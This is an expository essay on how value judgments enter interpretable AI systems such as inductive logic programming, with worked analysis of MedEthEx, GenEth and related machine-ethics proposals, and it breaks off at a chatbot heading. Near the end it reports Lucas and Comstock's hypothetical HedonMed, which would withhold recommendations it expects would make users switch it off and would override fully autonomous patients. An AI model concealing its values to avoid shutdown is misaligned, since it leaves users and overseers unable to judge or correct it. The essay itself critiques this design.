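# Where value judgments sit in AI systems that are interpretable by construction

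## What these systems are, and why their value judgments have to be supplied

An AI system is interpretable by construction when people can read the procedure it actually uses to reach its decisions. A short list of if-then rules is the simplest example. By contrast, the learned numbers in a "black box" such as a large neural network mean nothing to a reader. In post-hoc explanation, engineers fit a second, simpler model to the black box and read that instead. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, object that the simpler model often fails to match the original, and they recommend building readable systems from the start, particularly for decisions with ethical weight. Programmers have been attempting this since at least 2004.

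Much of the appeal of these systems is that if people can read how a system decides, they should presumably also be able to read its value judgments. Value judgments are judgments about what is good, forbidden or more important, rather than about what is the case. But people give these systems names for properties, scores, labels, rules, lists of concepts and penalties for different errors, which are together called supplied knowledge. A system can therefore have a perfectly readable procedure and still get its values from something that people put in earlier and that the procedure does not display.

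### The three families

A rule learner produces explicit rules from examples. The rules usually form a logic program, in which each one has the shape

$$H \leftarrow A_1, \dots, A_m, \text{not } A_{m+1}, \dots, \text{not } A_n.$$

The conclusion $H$, or head, holds if the body's plain conditions are true and the system can safely assume that those after "not" are false. A rule with an empty body is a fact. Heads and bodies consist of predicates, named properties or relations such as harm(x), applied to particular things.

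Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the standard way to learn such rules. The learner receives background knowledge $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$. It searches for a set of rules $R$ such that $B$ and $R$ together entail every positive example and none of the negative ones. People limit this search by writing templates, or mode declarations, that fix which predicates may appear in a rule's head or body and how often. These limits make up the language bias. Dyoub and colleagues applied ILP to customer-service chatbots. A trainer describes a case in facts and adds an ethical evaluation, and the learner generalises to rules for evaluating later cases. MedEthEx, an earlier system for advising on medical dilemmas, used ILP to learn when one action supersedes another.

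A neurosymbolic predictor combines a neural network that recognises symbols with logical rules that derive the answer from them. In a driving system, for example, the network might detect a red light or a pedestrian in the camera image, and a hand-written rule would derive "stop" from either. A symbol's grounding is its link to the thing it should stand for. Training often checks only the final answer, so the network can ground its symbols wrongly even when the answers are correct and the rules are satisfied. Researchers call this failure a reasoning shortcut.

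A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a layer of human-named concepts in the middle. Given a knee X-ray, it might first predict "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space" and then grade the arthritis from those predictions alone. These names can also mislead, because a concept's predicted value may carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem called leakage.

| Family | What people supply | What training settles |
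|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | Predicates, background facts and rules, labelled examples, templates, sometimes scores and error costs | The rules |
| Neurosymbolic predictor | The list of symbols, usually the rules, labels for the final answers, sometimes labels for the symbols | How the network recognises each symbol |
| Concept bottleneck model | The list of concepts, concept labels for the training examples, labels for the final answers, the weight of concept errors against answer errors | How the network recognises each concept, and how much each concept counts toward the answer |

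The readable part of a system is sometimes written by people rather than learned. In a neurosymbolic predictor, for example, people have usually written the rules, so they learn nothing new by reading them back.

### What "inspectable values" can mean

Suppose a rule learner for a care home returned the following rule, which is invented for illustration:

`impermissible(X) ← action(X), harm(X), not consent(X)`

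Anyone who knows the notation can read the rule, under which an action is impermissible if it does harm and nothing establishes that the person consented. A reader could then object to it, for instance because it would let staff do anything to a resident who had agreed.

The rule can be readable even when its terms are not. It doesn't specify whether "harm" includes a skipped dose, a humiliating remark, or a risk that never materialised. That depends on the instructions given to the people who labelled the cases, or on a network that outputs "harm" with some probability. Readers who have only the rule will supply their own meaning for the word, and two of them may approve the same rule while imagining different systems.

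Somebody decided that harm and consent belonged in the vocabulary and that, say, fairness between residents did not. They or someone else also decided that missing information about consent should count as absence of consent. A design document might explain the reasons for these decisions, but often none exists, and then readers can't recover the reasons from the rule itself.

Claims about interpretability mostly concern the rule. Grote and Buchholz's *Shaking up the dogma* starts from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's definition, which requires an interpretable model to be "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects the known structure of its domain. A model can satisfy that definition without any record of what its terms mean or why its builders chose them. Dyoub and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants could not work out a relational concept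 from the data themselves, but applied the definition correctly once an ILP system had produced it. This is good evidence that people can use a learned rule, but it doesn't show whether they would have picked the same predicates.

### Where a verdict comes from in a logic program

A program made of if-then rules can't derive that anything is "impermissible" unless some rule or fact has that word in its head. In the simplest case, where no rule contains "not", the program starts with an empty set of conclusions, adds the head of every rule whose body the set already satisfies, and repeats until nothing new appears. Facts enter in the first round because they have no body to satisfy. Every conclusion is therefore the head of some rule or fact, so if "impermissible" is in no head, no round can add it, however many facts about pain, money or consent the program contains.

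Programs with "not" may have several acceptable sets of conclusions, or none, but every conclusion in a set must still be the head of a rule whose body holds in that set. Rules with an empty head act as constraints, which discard sets of conclusions without adding anything to them.

An omission can still produce a verdict. Consider a program that contains the line

`permissible(X) ← not impermissible(X)`

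and no rule about what is impermissible. It permits everything. Somebody typed that line too, and it is easy to overlook because it looks like bookkeeping.

A learner can add new rules about "impermissible" because the templates allow the word in a rule's head and the examples already contain it. The trainer made the judgment when marking the examples, and the learner worked out which described features go along with those marks. So the judgment comes from a label or from a rule. The same holds for the other two families, which rely less on logic. A neurosymbolic predictor derives "stop" because a rule has "stop" in its head, and a concept bottleneck model can answer only in the categories of its training labels. Dyoub and colleagues seem to accept this. They want ethical rules to come from competent judges or ethicists, and any machine-generated rules to have the consensus of ethicists.

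### Hume's gap and Prior's objection

The argument about rule heads is an instance of a much older one. In 1739 David Hume complained that writers on morality move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" and never explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others". Hume's Law, as philosophers now call it, is the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2021), Russell counts it as controversial in both logic and ethics, with many philosophers on each side.

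The best-known logical objection to Hume's Law is Arthur Prior's, from 1960. Pigden (2025) presents it as a dilemma in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ..." Call the second sentence D. If D is a moral sentence, then a non-moral premise has entailed a moral conclusion. If D is not a moral sentence, then D and "tea-drinking is *not* common in England" are two non-moral premises that together entail a moral conclusion, that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, Hume's Law as people usually state it is false.

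This looks like a trick. Pigden's explanation, first published in 1989, is that a valid argument cannot create new content. In the step from tea to D, one could replace the clause about New Zealanders with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the argument would remain valid, so the moral content there is vacuous. Gerhard Schurz proved a related result in 1997. If a valid argument has an "ought" in its conclusion but none in its premises, one can replace whatever is inside the scope of the "ought" with anything else and the argument will still be valid.

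Both replies have drawbacks. Pigden has to deny that "ought" is ever a logical word, and therefore that deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) is genuine logic. Schurz needs an agreed list of normative words before starting, and Russell points out that the two sides often disagree about that list.

Russell's approach avoids the list by looking at what can make a sentence false. A model, in this setting, contains a set of possible worlds $W$, one of which is actual, and a non-empty subset $S$ of ideal worlds. "It ought to be that $p$" is true when $p$ holds in every world in $S$. Now keep everything else fixed and change which worlds count as ideal. A sentence is normative if some such shift can turn it from true to false. "Tea-drinking is common in England" does not react to the shift, while "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" does. The theorem then reads:

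> If the premises $\Gamma$ are not normative and the conclusion $\varphi$ is, then $\Gamma$ does not entail $\varphi$, unless $\varphi$ stays true under every shift of every model in which $\Gamma$ is true.

To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then some model makes $\Gamma$ true and has a shift in which $\varphi$ is false. Shifts preserve the truth of $\Gamma$, so the shifted model makes $\Gamma$ true and $\varphi$ false. Therefore $\Gamma$ does not entail $\varphi$.

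Prior's first argument falls under the exception because, if tea-drinking is common, D is true whatever the ideal worlds are. His second argument has normative premises, since D and the claim that tea-drinking is not common can together change from true to false when the ideal worlds change. The two arguments rely on opposite claims about tea-drinking, so nobody can chain them together to reach a verdict on New Zealanders from true premises.

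The exception covers more than contrived examples. George Mavrodes raised the case in 1964 that if "ought" implies "can", as many moral philosophers hold, then "this is impossible" entails "this is not obligatory". Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, rejected the unlimited form of Hume's Law on the similar ground that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Vranas was criticizing an earlier theorem in Restall and Russell (2010), *Barriers to Consequence*, which had no exception clause and left mixed sentences like D unclassified. The 2021 theorem fixes both problems.

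The exception is of little use to someone building an AI system. Any norm it allows holds under *every* choice of ideal worlds, given the facts, so it can't distinguish a kind system from a cruel one. For a program to favour one set of standards over another, the standards have to be among its premises.

As Pigden stresses, the theorem does not show that values are subjective or that moral sentences lack truth values. Structurally similar barriers block inferences from particular facts to universal claims and from the past to the future, and nobody concludes from this that claims about the future are not really true or false. There may be moral facts, and a trainer's labels may track them, but someone would still have to supply the labels.

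### Thick terms

Many normative words are harder to spot than the ones discussed so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, by Pekka Väyrynen, contrasts "bad", which evaluates an act and describes almost nothing about it, with "selfish" and "cruel". Calling an act selfish normally condemns it, but an act is selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to a certain degree. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985 for terms that describe and evaluate at once.

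A thick term such as "cruel" can pass for a fact in a list of predicates. A data file might contain the line `cruel(act_17)` next to `duration(act_17, 40)`, in the same format. If a rule then concludes "impermissible" from "cruel", most of the moral judgment was already made when an annotator decided that act 17 was cruel. A programmer who tries to avoid this by defining "selfish" through measurable quantities still has to choose a threshold for how much priority to oneself is too much, and that choice is also a value judgment.

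Philippa Foot used thick terms such as "rude" to argue against Hume's Law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* discusses her argument first among the reasons for caring about such concepts. Roughly, if an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, then it is rude. The conditions look factual and "rude" is a criticism, so facts seem to entail an evaluation. How much this proves depends on how the criticism is connected to the word. Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* describes the standard view, that evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning. The alternative is that speakers merely convey the evaluation in using the term, much as tone of voice conveys annoyance.

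The dispute is less urgent for a logic program. The program cannot derive `rude(X)` from offence and disrespect unless someone writes a rule that concludes it, whether they regard that rule as a definition or an ethical claim. If "rude" conveys criticism only through how speakers use it, the program needs another rule to make rudeness a reason against acting.

Fixed rules also handle changes of context badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers hold that a thick term can be positive in one context and negative in another. Rudeness may occasionally be a merit, for instance in satire. Whoever writes a rule that always counts rudeness against an act takes a side on this question. Professional codes have a similar weakness. Dyoub and colleagues note that words like "honesty" and "confidentiality" are hard to apply in the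 abstract and may change their meaning with the setting. They give this as a reason to learn from cases, which is fair, but someone still has to judge the cases.

### Does the learning step add values of its own?

Hume's Law applies to deduction, whereas learning from examples is a form of induction. Examples never determine which general rule to draw from them, because many rules fit the same cases but give different answers for new ones. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and some argue from it that values enter in the learning step itself. If so, even flawless labels would not make a learner neutral.

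*Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg) examines two versions of the argument. In Johnson's (2024) version, every learner needs assumptions that go beyond the data, called "canons", such as simplicity and consistency with accepted theory. Defenders of value-free science call these canons epistemic, meaning that they serve truth rather than a moral or social end. Johnson doubts that the canons can be separated from such ends. Choosing one canon over another needs its own justification, which is likely to appeal to social aims, and a canon may itself have social content. In the example, trials of a sleeping drug ignored metabolic differences between men and women. Taking the male body as the standard case looked like simplicity, and women were given doses that were too high.

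Sterkenburg responds by splitting a learning algorithm into two parts. One is a general learning rule. For classification the most basic is empirical risk minimisation: from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, choose the one with the fewest errors on the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i].$$

The other part is the inductive bias, here the choice of $\mathcal{H}$. The learning rule has a mathematical justification. The chosen model will with high probability be nearly as accurate on new cases as the best model in $\mathcal{H}$, provided that the examples are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution, $\mathcal{H}$ is limited enough and the sample is large enough. This guarantee does not hold if $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible model. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner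 does badly on some possible distribution, so someone has to restrict $\mathcal{H}$, which means making an assumption about what the world is like.

Sterkenburg therefore finds several steps in the argument too quick. An assumption need not be a value. A chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can build that belief into a learner, which will then generalise from a few samples of a salt to all of them. The chemist's motive is a belief about crystals rather than a value. If Hume's scepticism about induction leaves such assumptions without an ultimate justification, moral and social values can't provide one either. Johnson's doubts about canons also rely on the social setting in which people choose them, but the general learning rules came from theoretical work on rational inference and accurate prediction, which an engineer in any setting can appeal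 to.

Dotan (2021) argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that, without assumptions, accuracy gives no basis for choosing between hypotheses. Other epistemic virtues would need a justification that does not rely on accuracy, so Dotan sees non-epistemic values as natural candidates for guiding the choice. Sterkenburg replies that people can use what they know about the domain to restrict the class of models, and that they do this because they want accuracy.

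However, Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical choices in building a system count as values in the moral sense. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had to make such choices when they built a network that read handwritten digits. Knowledge about images motivated much of its design, but the team also had to choose starting weights and an error measure that their training method could handle, and no evidence singled out the choices they made. Sterkenburg also treats the choice of outputs and error measure as part of stating the problem, before solving it, but admits that the boundary is blurry in practice. The analysis mostly sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which many philosophers consider the strongest. According to this argument, how much error to tolerate depends on what the errors do to people. Mistakes in recognising human shapes are more tolerable in a program that switches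 on an office light than in one that steers a car.

Rule learners do fairly well in one respect, because their inductive bias sits in templates and background knowledge that somebody wrote down and others can read. But Sterkenburg's best defence becomes awkward when the thing to predict is itself a verdict. The same template could express "Trainers usually object to hidden fees", which is a factual belief like the one about crystals, or "Hiding a fee is wrong", which is not. If the builders say they only want to predict the trainers' verdicts, then accuracy is an epistemic aim, and the value judgment lies in the decision to let those verdicts govern the system's behaviour.

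Grote and Buchholz take Sterkenburg's position further. They dispute the view, held by many philosophers, that builders must choose between an accurate model and an interpretable one and that only moral values can settle the choice. They argue that a real trade-off exists only if the two aims conflict and neither option is clearly better. Sometimes the aims do not conflict. Rudin used three rules based only on age and number of past crimes to match the accuracy of COMPAS, a complex commercial model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested. Sometimes one aim clearly matters more, as with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Researchers there want the best predictions they can get, because they will check them by experiment and do not yet understand the folding mechanism. Grote and Buchholz add that they know of no proof that the trade-off exists in general.

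They are probably right that people have declared this trade-off inevitable too readily. But their result requires a well-specified domain and purpose, and they do not claim that models are value-neutral. The easy cases for readable models also involve structured data with naturally meaningful features, which people have already named. In the case of COMPAS, a readable model is equally accurate, so a court could drop the opaque one without predicting any worse. Someone has still decided that re-arrest is the outcome to predict and that a defendant's age may count against them.

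## Learning ethical rules from scored cases

MedEthEx, the medical adviser mentioned above, is small enough that a reader can check every human judgment in it by hand. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, built it on W. D. Ross's theory that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross had no method for settling conflicts between duties beyond consulting one's intuition. Anderson and colleagues thought relying on intuition would let people rationalise whatever they already wanted to do, so they set out to learn a method from cases on which ethicists agree.

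### One dilemma, three duties, four cases

MedEthEx handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. For each action, someone scores each duty from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction).

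The team gave the scores fixed meanings. A −2 for nonmaleficence means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. A −2 for beneficence means the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly. Trying again always gets −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal gets +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. With three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases.

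The team trained the system on four of the cases. The verdicts came from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the project's ethicist.

| Case | What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Score differences (nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
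| 2 | A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3 | Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4 | Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because (his doctor thinks) he is depressed | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

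The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's. For the cancer patient, trying again scores (+1, +1, −1) and accepting scores (−1, −1, +1), which gives (2, 2, −2). Swapping the two actions in each case produced four negative examples.

From these eight examples the learner had to define the relation supersedes(a, b), which is true when action a is ethically preferable to action b. Its language bias allowed only lower bounds on the three differences. Writing $\Delta$ for a's score minus b's, and leaving out bounds of −4 because every case meets them, the result is that a supersedes b if at least one of these clauses holds:

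1. $\Delta_{aut} \ge 3$
2. $\Delta_{non} \ge -1$ and $\Delta_{ben} \ge -3$ and $\Delta_{aut} \ge -1$
3. $\Delta_{non} \ge 1$ and $\Delta_{aut} \ge -2$
4. $\Delta_{ben} \ge 3$ and $\Delta_{aut} \ge -2$

Under this rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

This rule cannot be written as a weighted sum of the three duties. Suppose the duties had positive weights $w_N$, $w_B$ and $w_A$. The cancer case would require $2w_N + 2w_B > 2w_A$, so $w_N + w_B$ would have to exceed $w_A$. The religious refusal would require $3w_A > 4w_N + 4w_B$, so $w_N + w_B$ would have to be less than three quarters of $w_A$. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. Anderson and colleagues give this kind of failure as a reason for using ILP.

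The four verdicts settle 16 of the 18 possible cases, assuming only that a preferable action stays preferable if it does better on some duty and no worse on the others. Accepting the religious refusal was judged preferable despite the maximum harm and the maximum lost benefit, so that verdict settles all nine cases in which the patient decides with full autonomy. The other three verdicts settle seven of the remaining nine. In the last two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and accepting it would lead to some harm, or severe harm, but no loss of benefit. Under the learned clauses, trying again is preferable in both, because the learning algorithm is biased towards clauses that constrain as few duties as possible.

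Anderson and colleagues think the learned principle supports Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them, since any harm justifies a challenge but only a large loss of benefit does. However, a rule that required severe harm, severe loss of benefit, or some of each would also fit all four training cases, and it would treat harm and benefit alike. The difference in treatment comes from a case that the training verdicts don't settle. The team counts all 14 untrained cases as correctly covered, so its ethicist presumably agreed with the learner's output on that case. If so, the support for Ross comes from the ethicist's agreement, and the learning adds little.

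### Changing one score

Changing one score by one point can reverse MedEthEx's recommendation, even when the rule stays the same. In the cancer patient's case, the scores for trying again minus those for accepting the refusal are (2, 2, −2). This satisfies clause 3, so MedEthEx recommends another attempt at persuasion. If a different clinician judged the same patient's refusal to be fully autonomous, accepting it would score +2 for autonomy instead of +1. The difference would then be (2, 2, −3), which satisfies no clause. The reverse comparison, (−2, −2, 3), satisfies clause 1, so MedEthEx would recommend accepting the refusal.

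The autonomy score affects the system's recommendations more than any other number. The choice between +1 and +2 reverses the recommendation in seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, including the one in the cancer case.

This number is also hard to get right. Following the bioethics literature, Anderson and colleagues count a decision as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is free of external constraints, such as pressure or lack of money, and internal ones, including pain, the effects of medication, and "irrational fears or values that will likely change over time". By these criteria, the man who will die for his religion decides autonomously, while the man who has resigned himself to life with a facial growth does not. Both judgments are defensible, but a convert of six months might well change his values, and resignation after years of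 rejection need not be irrational. Someone who reads only the four clauses will see a threshold for autonomy but not these questions about how to judge it.

### The questions behind the scores

During training, an ethicist scores each duty directly, choosing among labels from "very satisfied" to "very violated". A nurse using the finished adviser instead answers questions about the case, and the interface converts the answers into scores. It uses one finite-state automaton for each duty, which is essentially a flowchart. Each answer leads to another question, a score, or a request for more information. The team derived these flowcharts from what ethicists know about the dilemma.

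In an invented example, the first question in the flowchart for autonomy might be whether the patient understands what will happen without treatment. "No" leads to a score of +1, and "yes" leads to further questions, starting with one about pressure from relatives. The nurse's answers look like plain facts. The value judgment is in the arrows, because somebody decided that a false belief about one's diagnosis lowers the score and a religious belief about medicine does not.

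A hospital could publish the flowcharts too, and a patient's family would probably learn more from them than from the four clauses. Even then, some of the weighing would stay hidden, because the team combined the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level for each duty. Whoever sets that level has to weigh a short, severe pain against a long, mild one before the system starts learning.

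### GenEth: letting the cases choose the features

MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) starts with no list for a domain and builds one in dialogue with an ethicist.

To use GenEth, an ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and then enters cases. For each case, the ethicist names the ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy, rates the degree to which each is present or absent in each action, and marks the preferable action. From these judgments, GenEth infers a duty to maximise features present in the preferable action and a duty to minimise features present in the other action.

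The learning loop then starts with the most permissive principle possible, under which every action is preferable to every other. The program raises the lower bounds on the duty differences until the principle no longer covers any negative case. If this excludes a positive case, the program adds another clause and raises its bounds in the same way. It continues until the clauses cover all the positive cases and none of the negative ones.

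Anderson and Anderson's running example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane when an object is ahead, so the car should not take control. In the second, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, so the car should take control. The ethicist named three features for these cases: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A third case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital, added two more features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people.

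The list of features grows when cases contradict each other. In the driver's swerve around the object, the ethicist gave both actions −1 for staying in lane. Suppose the ethicist had instead given taking control +1, reasoning that the car would return to its lane. The swerving driver and the drifting driver would then have identical scores on every feature but opposite verdicts. GenEth detects such contradictions. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist has to name a feature that one case has and the other lacks, or use a wider range of degrees. Here, the scores would leave out the fact that returning to the lane means hitting the object.

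This is probably the best idea in the system, because it makes people state a distinction they were already relying on. But it works only when two cases with equal scores get different verdicts. Otherwise, the program can't detect that a feature is missing. An ethicist who adjusts a score to fit the intended verdict will never see such a clash.

After six cases, GenEth returned a principle with five clauses. An action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, preventing a collision, or preventing imminent harm. It is also preferable if it does better on the speed limit and at most slightly worse on harm, or if it is at most slightly worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm together. Anderson and Anderson sensibly summarise this as staying in lane, avoiding collisions and injuries, and preventing speeding unless it may save a life.

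The clauses can produce contradictory rankings. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back. Taking control does better at staying in lane, which is enough under the clauses to make it preferable. But leaving the driver in control does better at preventing imminent harm, which is also enough, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and adding this case would force the program to repair the clauses. An advantage of readable rules is that a person can find this problem by hand, but someone has to look for it, and the plain-English summary would not prompt them to.

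### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about ethical dilemmas and compared their answers with the program's. They call this an Ethical Turing Test. The questions covered four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (One sentence in the paper suggests there were 28 questions per domain, but the totals fit only 28 overall.) Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with the program's.

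One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The four outsiders agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. A majority never disagreed with the program on any dilemma. The most contested domain was refused treatment, the MedEthEx dilemma.

About 60% of the questions, including six of the eight in the driving domain, were cases on which the team had trained the program. Agreement on these cases suggests that other ethicists share the project ethicist's verdicts, but it can't show that the learned principle extends correctly to new cases. The 88% figure combines both kinds of question, and guessing between two actions would match about half the time, so the result is weak evidence about the learning.

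The test can reveal disagreement with the project's scores, which the training cannot. The outside ethicists read a description in ordinary words, while the program works from the scores, so an ethicist who would have scored a situation differently may give a different answer. Anderson and Anderson expect to improve the agreement "by simply rewording test questions to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". That would make the test easier to pass for the wrong reason, because a question that describes the case in terms of the program's features encourages the ethicist to adopt the project's description. The test would then compare only how the ethicist and the program weigh those features.

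### Time and probability

Anderson and Anderson also decided that time and probability do not belong in an ethical principle. They call them "meta-features", which affect the values of features, and leave them to whichever other components of the system calculate an action's current scores.

This keeps the principle short, but it moves many of the ethical judgments into the component that scores harm. Before the principle applies, that component must turn both a one-in-ten chance of a fatal crash and a certain broken wrist into integers, and that conversion settles which is worse. The equivalent step was easier to inspect in Anderson and colleagues' earlier program Jeremy, a simple utilitarian calculator whose numbers are crude but visible to anyone who wants to object to them. Jeremy multiplied estimates of pleasure, from −2 to 2, by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 according to likelihood, and added up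 the products.

The Andersons designed a robot called EthEl to remind elderly patients to take their medicine. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock describe its scores for a patient they call Edith. After an hour's delay, a reminder scores (0, 0, −1) for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, because it would annoy Edith and achieve nothing. Some hours later it scores (1, 1, −1), and later still (2, 2, −1). How long the robot waits depends on how quickly the first two scores rise, which is not part of the rule that compares them.

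### Principles without ethicists' intuitions

The critics discussed so far could accept the Andersons' plan and ask only for better documentation of the scores. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reject the plan. They point out that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions. They doubt that ethicists' intuitions are more reliable than anyone else's, but admit that the review they cite for this examined whether ethicists behave according to their beliefs, not how reliable their intuitions are. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites more direct evidence: several studies found that professional ethicists show biases much like those of lay people when judging cases.

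Another objection concerns the Andersons' view that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be in a situation where doing nothing is itself a choice.

Hooker and Kim also attack the autonomy score. In their example, a company gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will please the media and benefit 10,000 shareholders. They argue that to forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This objection works against a system that adds up scores, but not against the clauses of MedEthEx, where a large enough advantage in autonomy decides the case regardless of the benefit on the other side. Their broader complaint, that the Andersons have no adequate account of what autonomy is,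 does not depend on the arithmetic.

In one example, a patient doesn't want to take a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the question is whether the system should notify a supervisor. Hooker and Kim reconstruct the Andersons' scores as (0, 1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, 2) for not notifying, which implies that the system should not notify. They deny that notifying violates autonomy at all, because although the patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, notification does not stop him from doing anything he plans to do.

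If they are right, both autonomy scores should be 0, and notifying leads by (0, 2, 0). The MedEthEx clauses then cannot rank the two actions, because clause 2 holds for both (0, 2, 0) and the reverse, (0, −2, 0), so each action supersedes the other. This never happens in the dilemma the team trained the system on, where the two actions always differ by at least 2 on autonomy. The range of cases in which the clauses make sense therefore depends on how autonomy is defined.

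Hooker and Kim's alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action has the form "if these conditions hold, do this". They call this an action plan and write it $C \Rightarrow A$. If certain reasons justify an action for one person, consistency requires that they justify it for anyone in the same position. This gives a generalization principle. A plan is acceptable for agent $a$ only if

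$$\Diamond P\big(C(a) \wedge A(a) \wedge \forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow A(x))\big),$$

where $P$ means "it is physically possible that" and $\Diamond$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that". In other words, $a$ must be able to believe that the reasons would still apply, and the action would still be possible, if everyone with those reasons acted on them. Take someone who steals a watch from a shop because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would lock its watches away, and he could no longer get away with it. The plan fails.

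A plan must also respect joint autonomy, so it must not interfere with other people's coherent action plans. If you are crossing an empty street to catch a bus, pulling you back interferes with your plan. But pulling you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed does not, because you planned to cross only if no cars were coming. Finally, among the plans that pass both tests, the agent should choose one that it can rationally expect to produce at least as much utility as any other.

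Hooker and Kim add a complication to the case of the patient who refuses medicine. Notification now makes him lose certain privileges, so a policy of notifying without his consent interferes with his plan to exercise them. But if he entered the institution knowing and accepting that refusal has this consequence, his rational plan is to exercise the privileges only when he has taken the medicine. The policy applies only when he hasn't, so it doesn't interfere with that plan.

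Hooker and Kim seem to go too far when they say that this procedure calls on human judgment "only in matters of fact", because a programmer still has to describe the plan at the right level of generality. In one of their examples, an ambulance driver uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss. The plan passes the test if it is described as "I am late for my boss and traffic is heavy", since that situation is rare, but fails if it is described as "it is really important to be on time". Hooker and Kim require the most general description that fits the driver's actual reasoning, but somebody has to decide what that reasoning was. They also don't analyze "interference" further, and their utility function measures whatever the agent regards as an end in itself, which is a value judgment by definition.

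Kim and colleagues are more careful about this. They accept the is-ought gap discussed earlier and place the norms in principles that need their own philosophical justification. Each principle yields a test proposition for a given plan, for example that thieves could still get away with theft if everyone stole. Machine learning only helps establish whether these propositions are true. They say they do not try to defend their particular principles. Their approach is an improvement for someone inspecting the system, because the contested premises are few and written down, but it gives a person who rejects those premises no more reason to accept the verdicts.

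### A utilitarian rival

Lucas and Comstock object to the Andersons' reliance on Ross and propose, as a thought experiment, a future agent called HedonMed with a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare. Roughly, this means finding an action that is good enough, though not necessarily the best, because it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. Autonomy counts because feeling in control is part of a good life. EthEl, as they understand it, would never override a fully autonomous patient, but HedonMed would in the rare cases where the patient's welfare required it.

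Lucas and Comstock concede that HedonMed would need ethicists at the start, since its initial values would also be numerical versions of experts' intuitions, and they ask where else anyone could begin. The difference is that as HedonMed acquires more information, its calculations may contradict those intuitions, and it would then follow the calculations.

Lucas and Comstock want HedonMed to consider how people will receive its decisions. If it calculates that a verdict would seem so inhumane that its users would switch it off, it has a decisive reason not to give that verdict. This is meant to keep the agent in line with its culture, but it also means that users could not infer its values from its recommendations, because it would withhold the ones that would alarm them.

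Lucas and Comstock also explain EthEl's decisions by adding up its three scores, but the published clauses don't work that way. In the MedEthEx training case about a religious refusal, adding the scores gives +3 for trying again and −2 for accepting, the opposite of the learned verdict. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) likewise describes MedEthEx and EthEl as computing weighted sums, even though Anderson and colleagues had rejected linear weights in 2006. Expert readers can misunderstand how a rule decides even when it is short and public.

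### Rules for a customer-service chatbot

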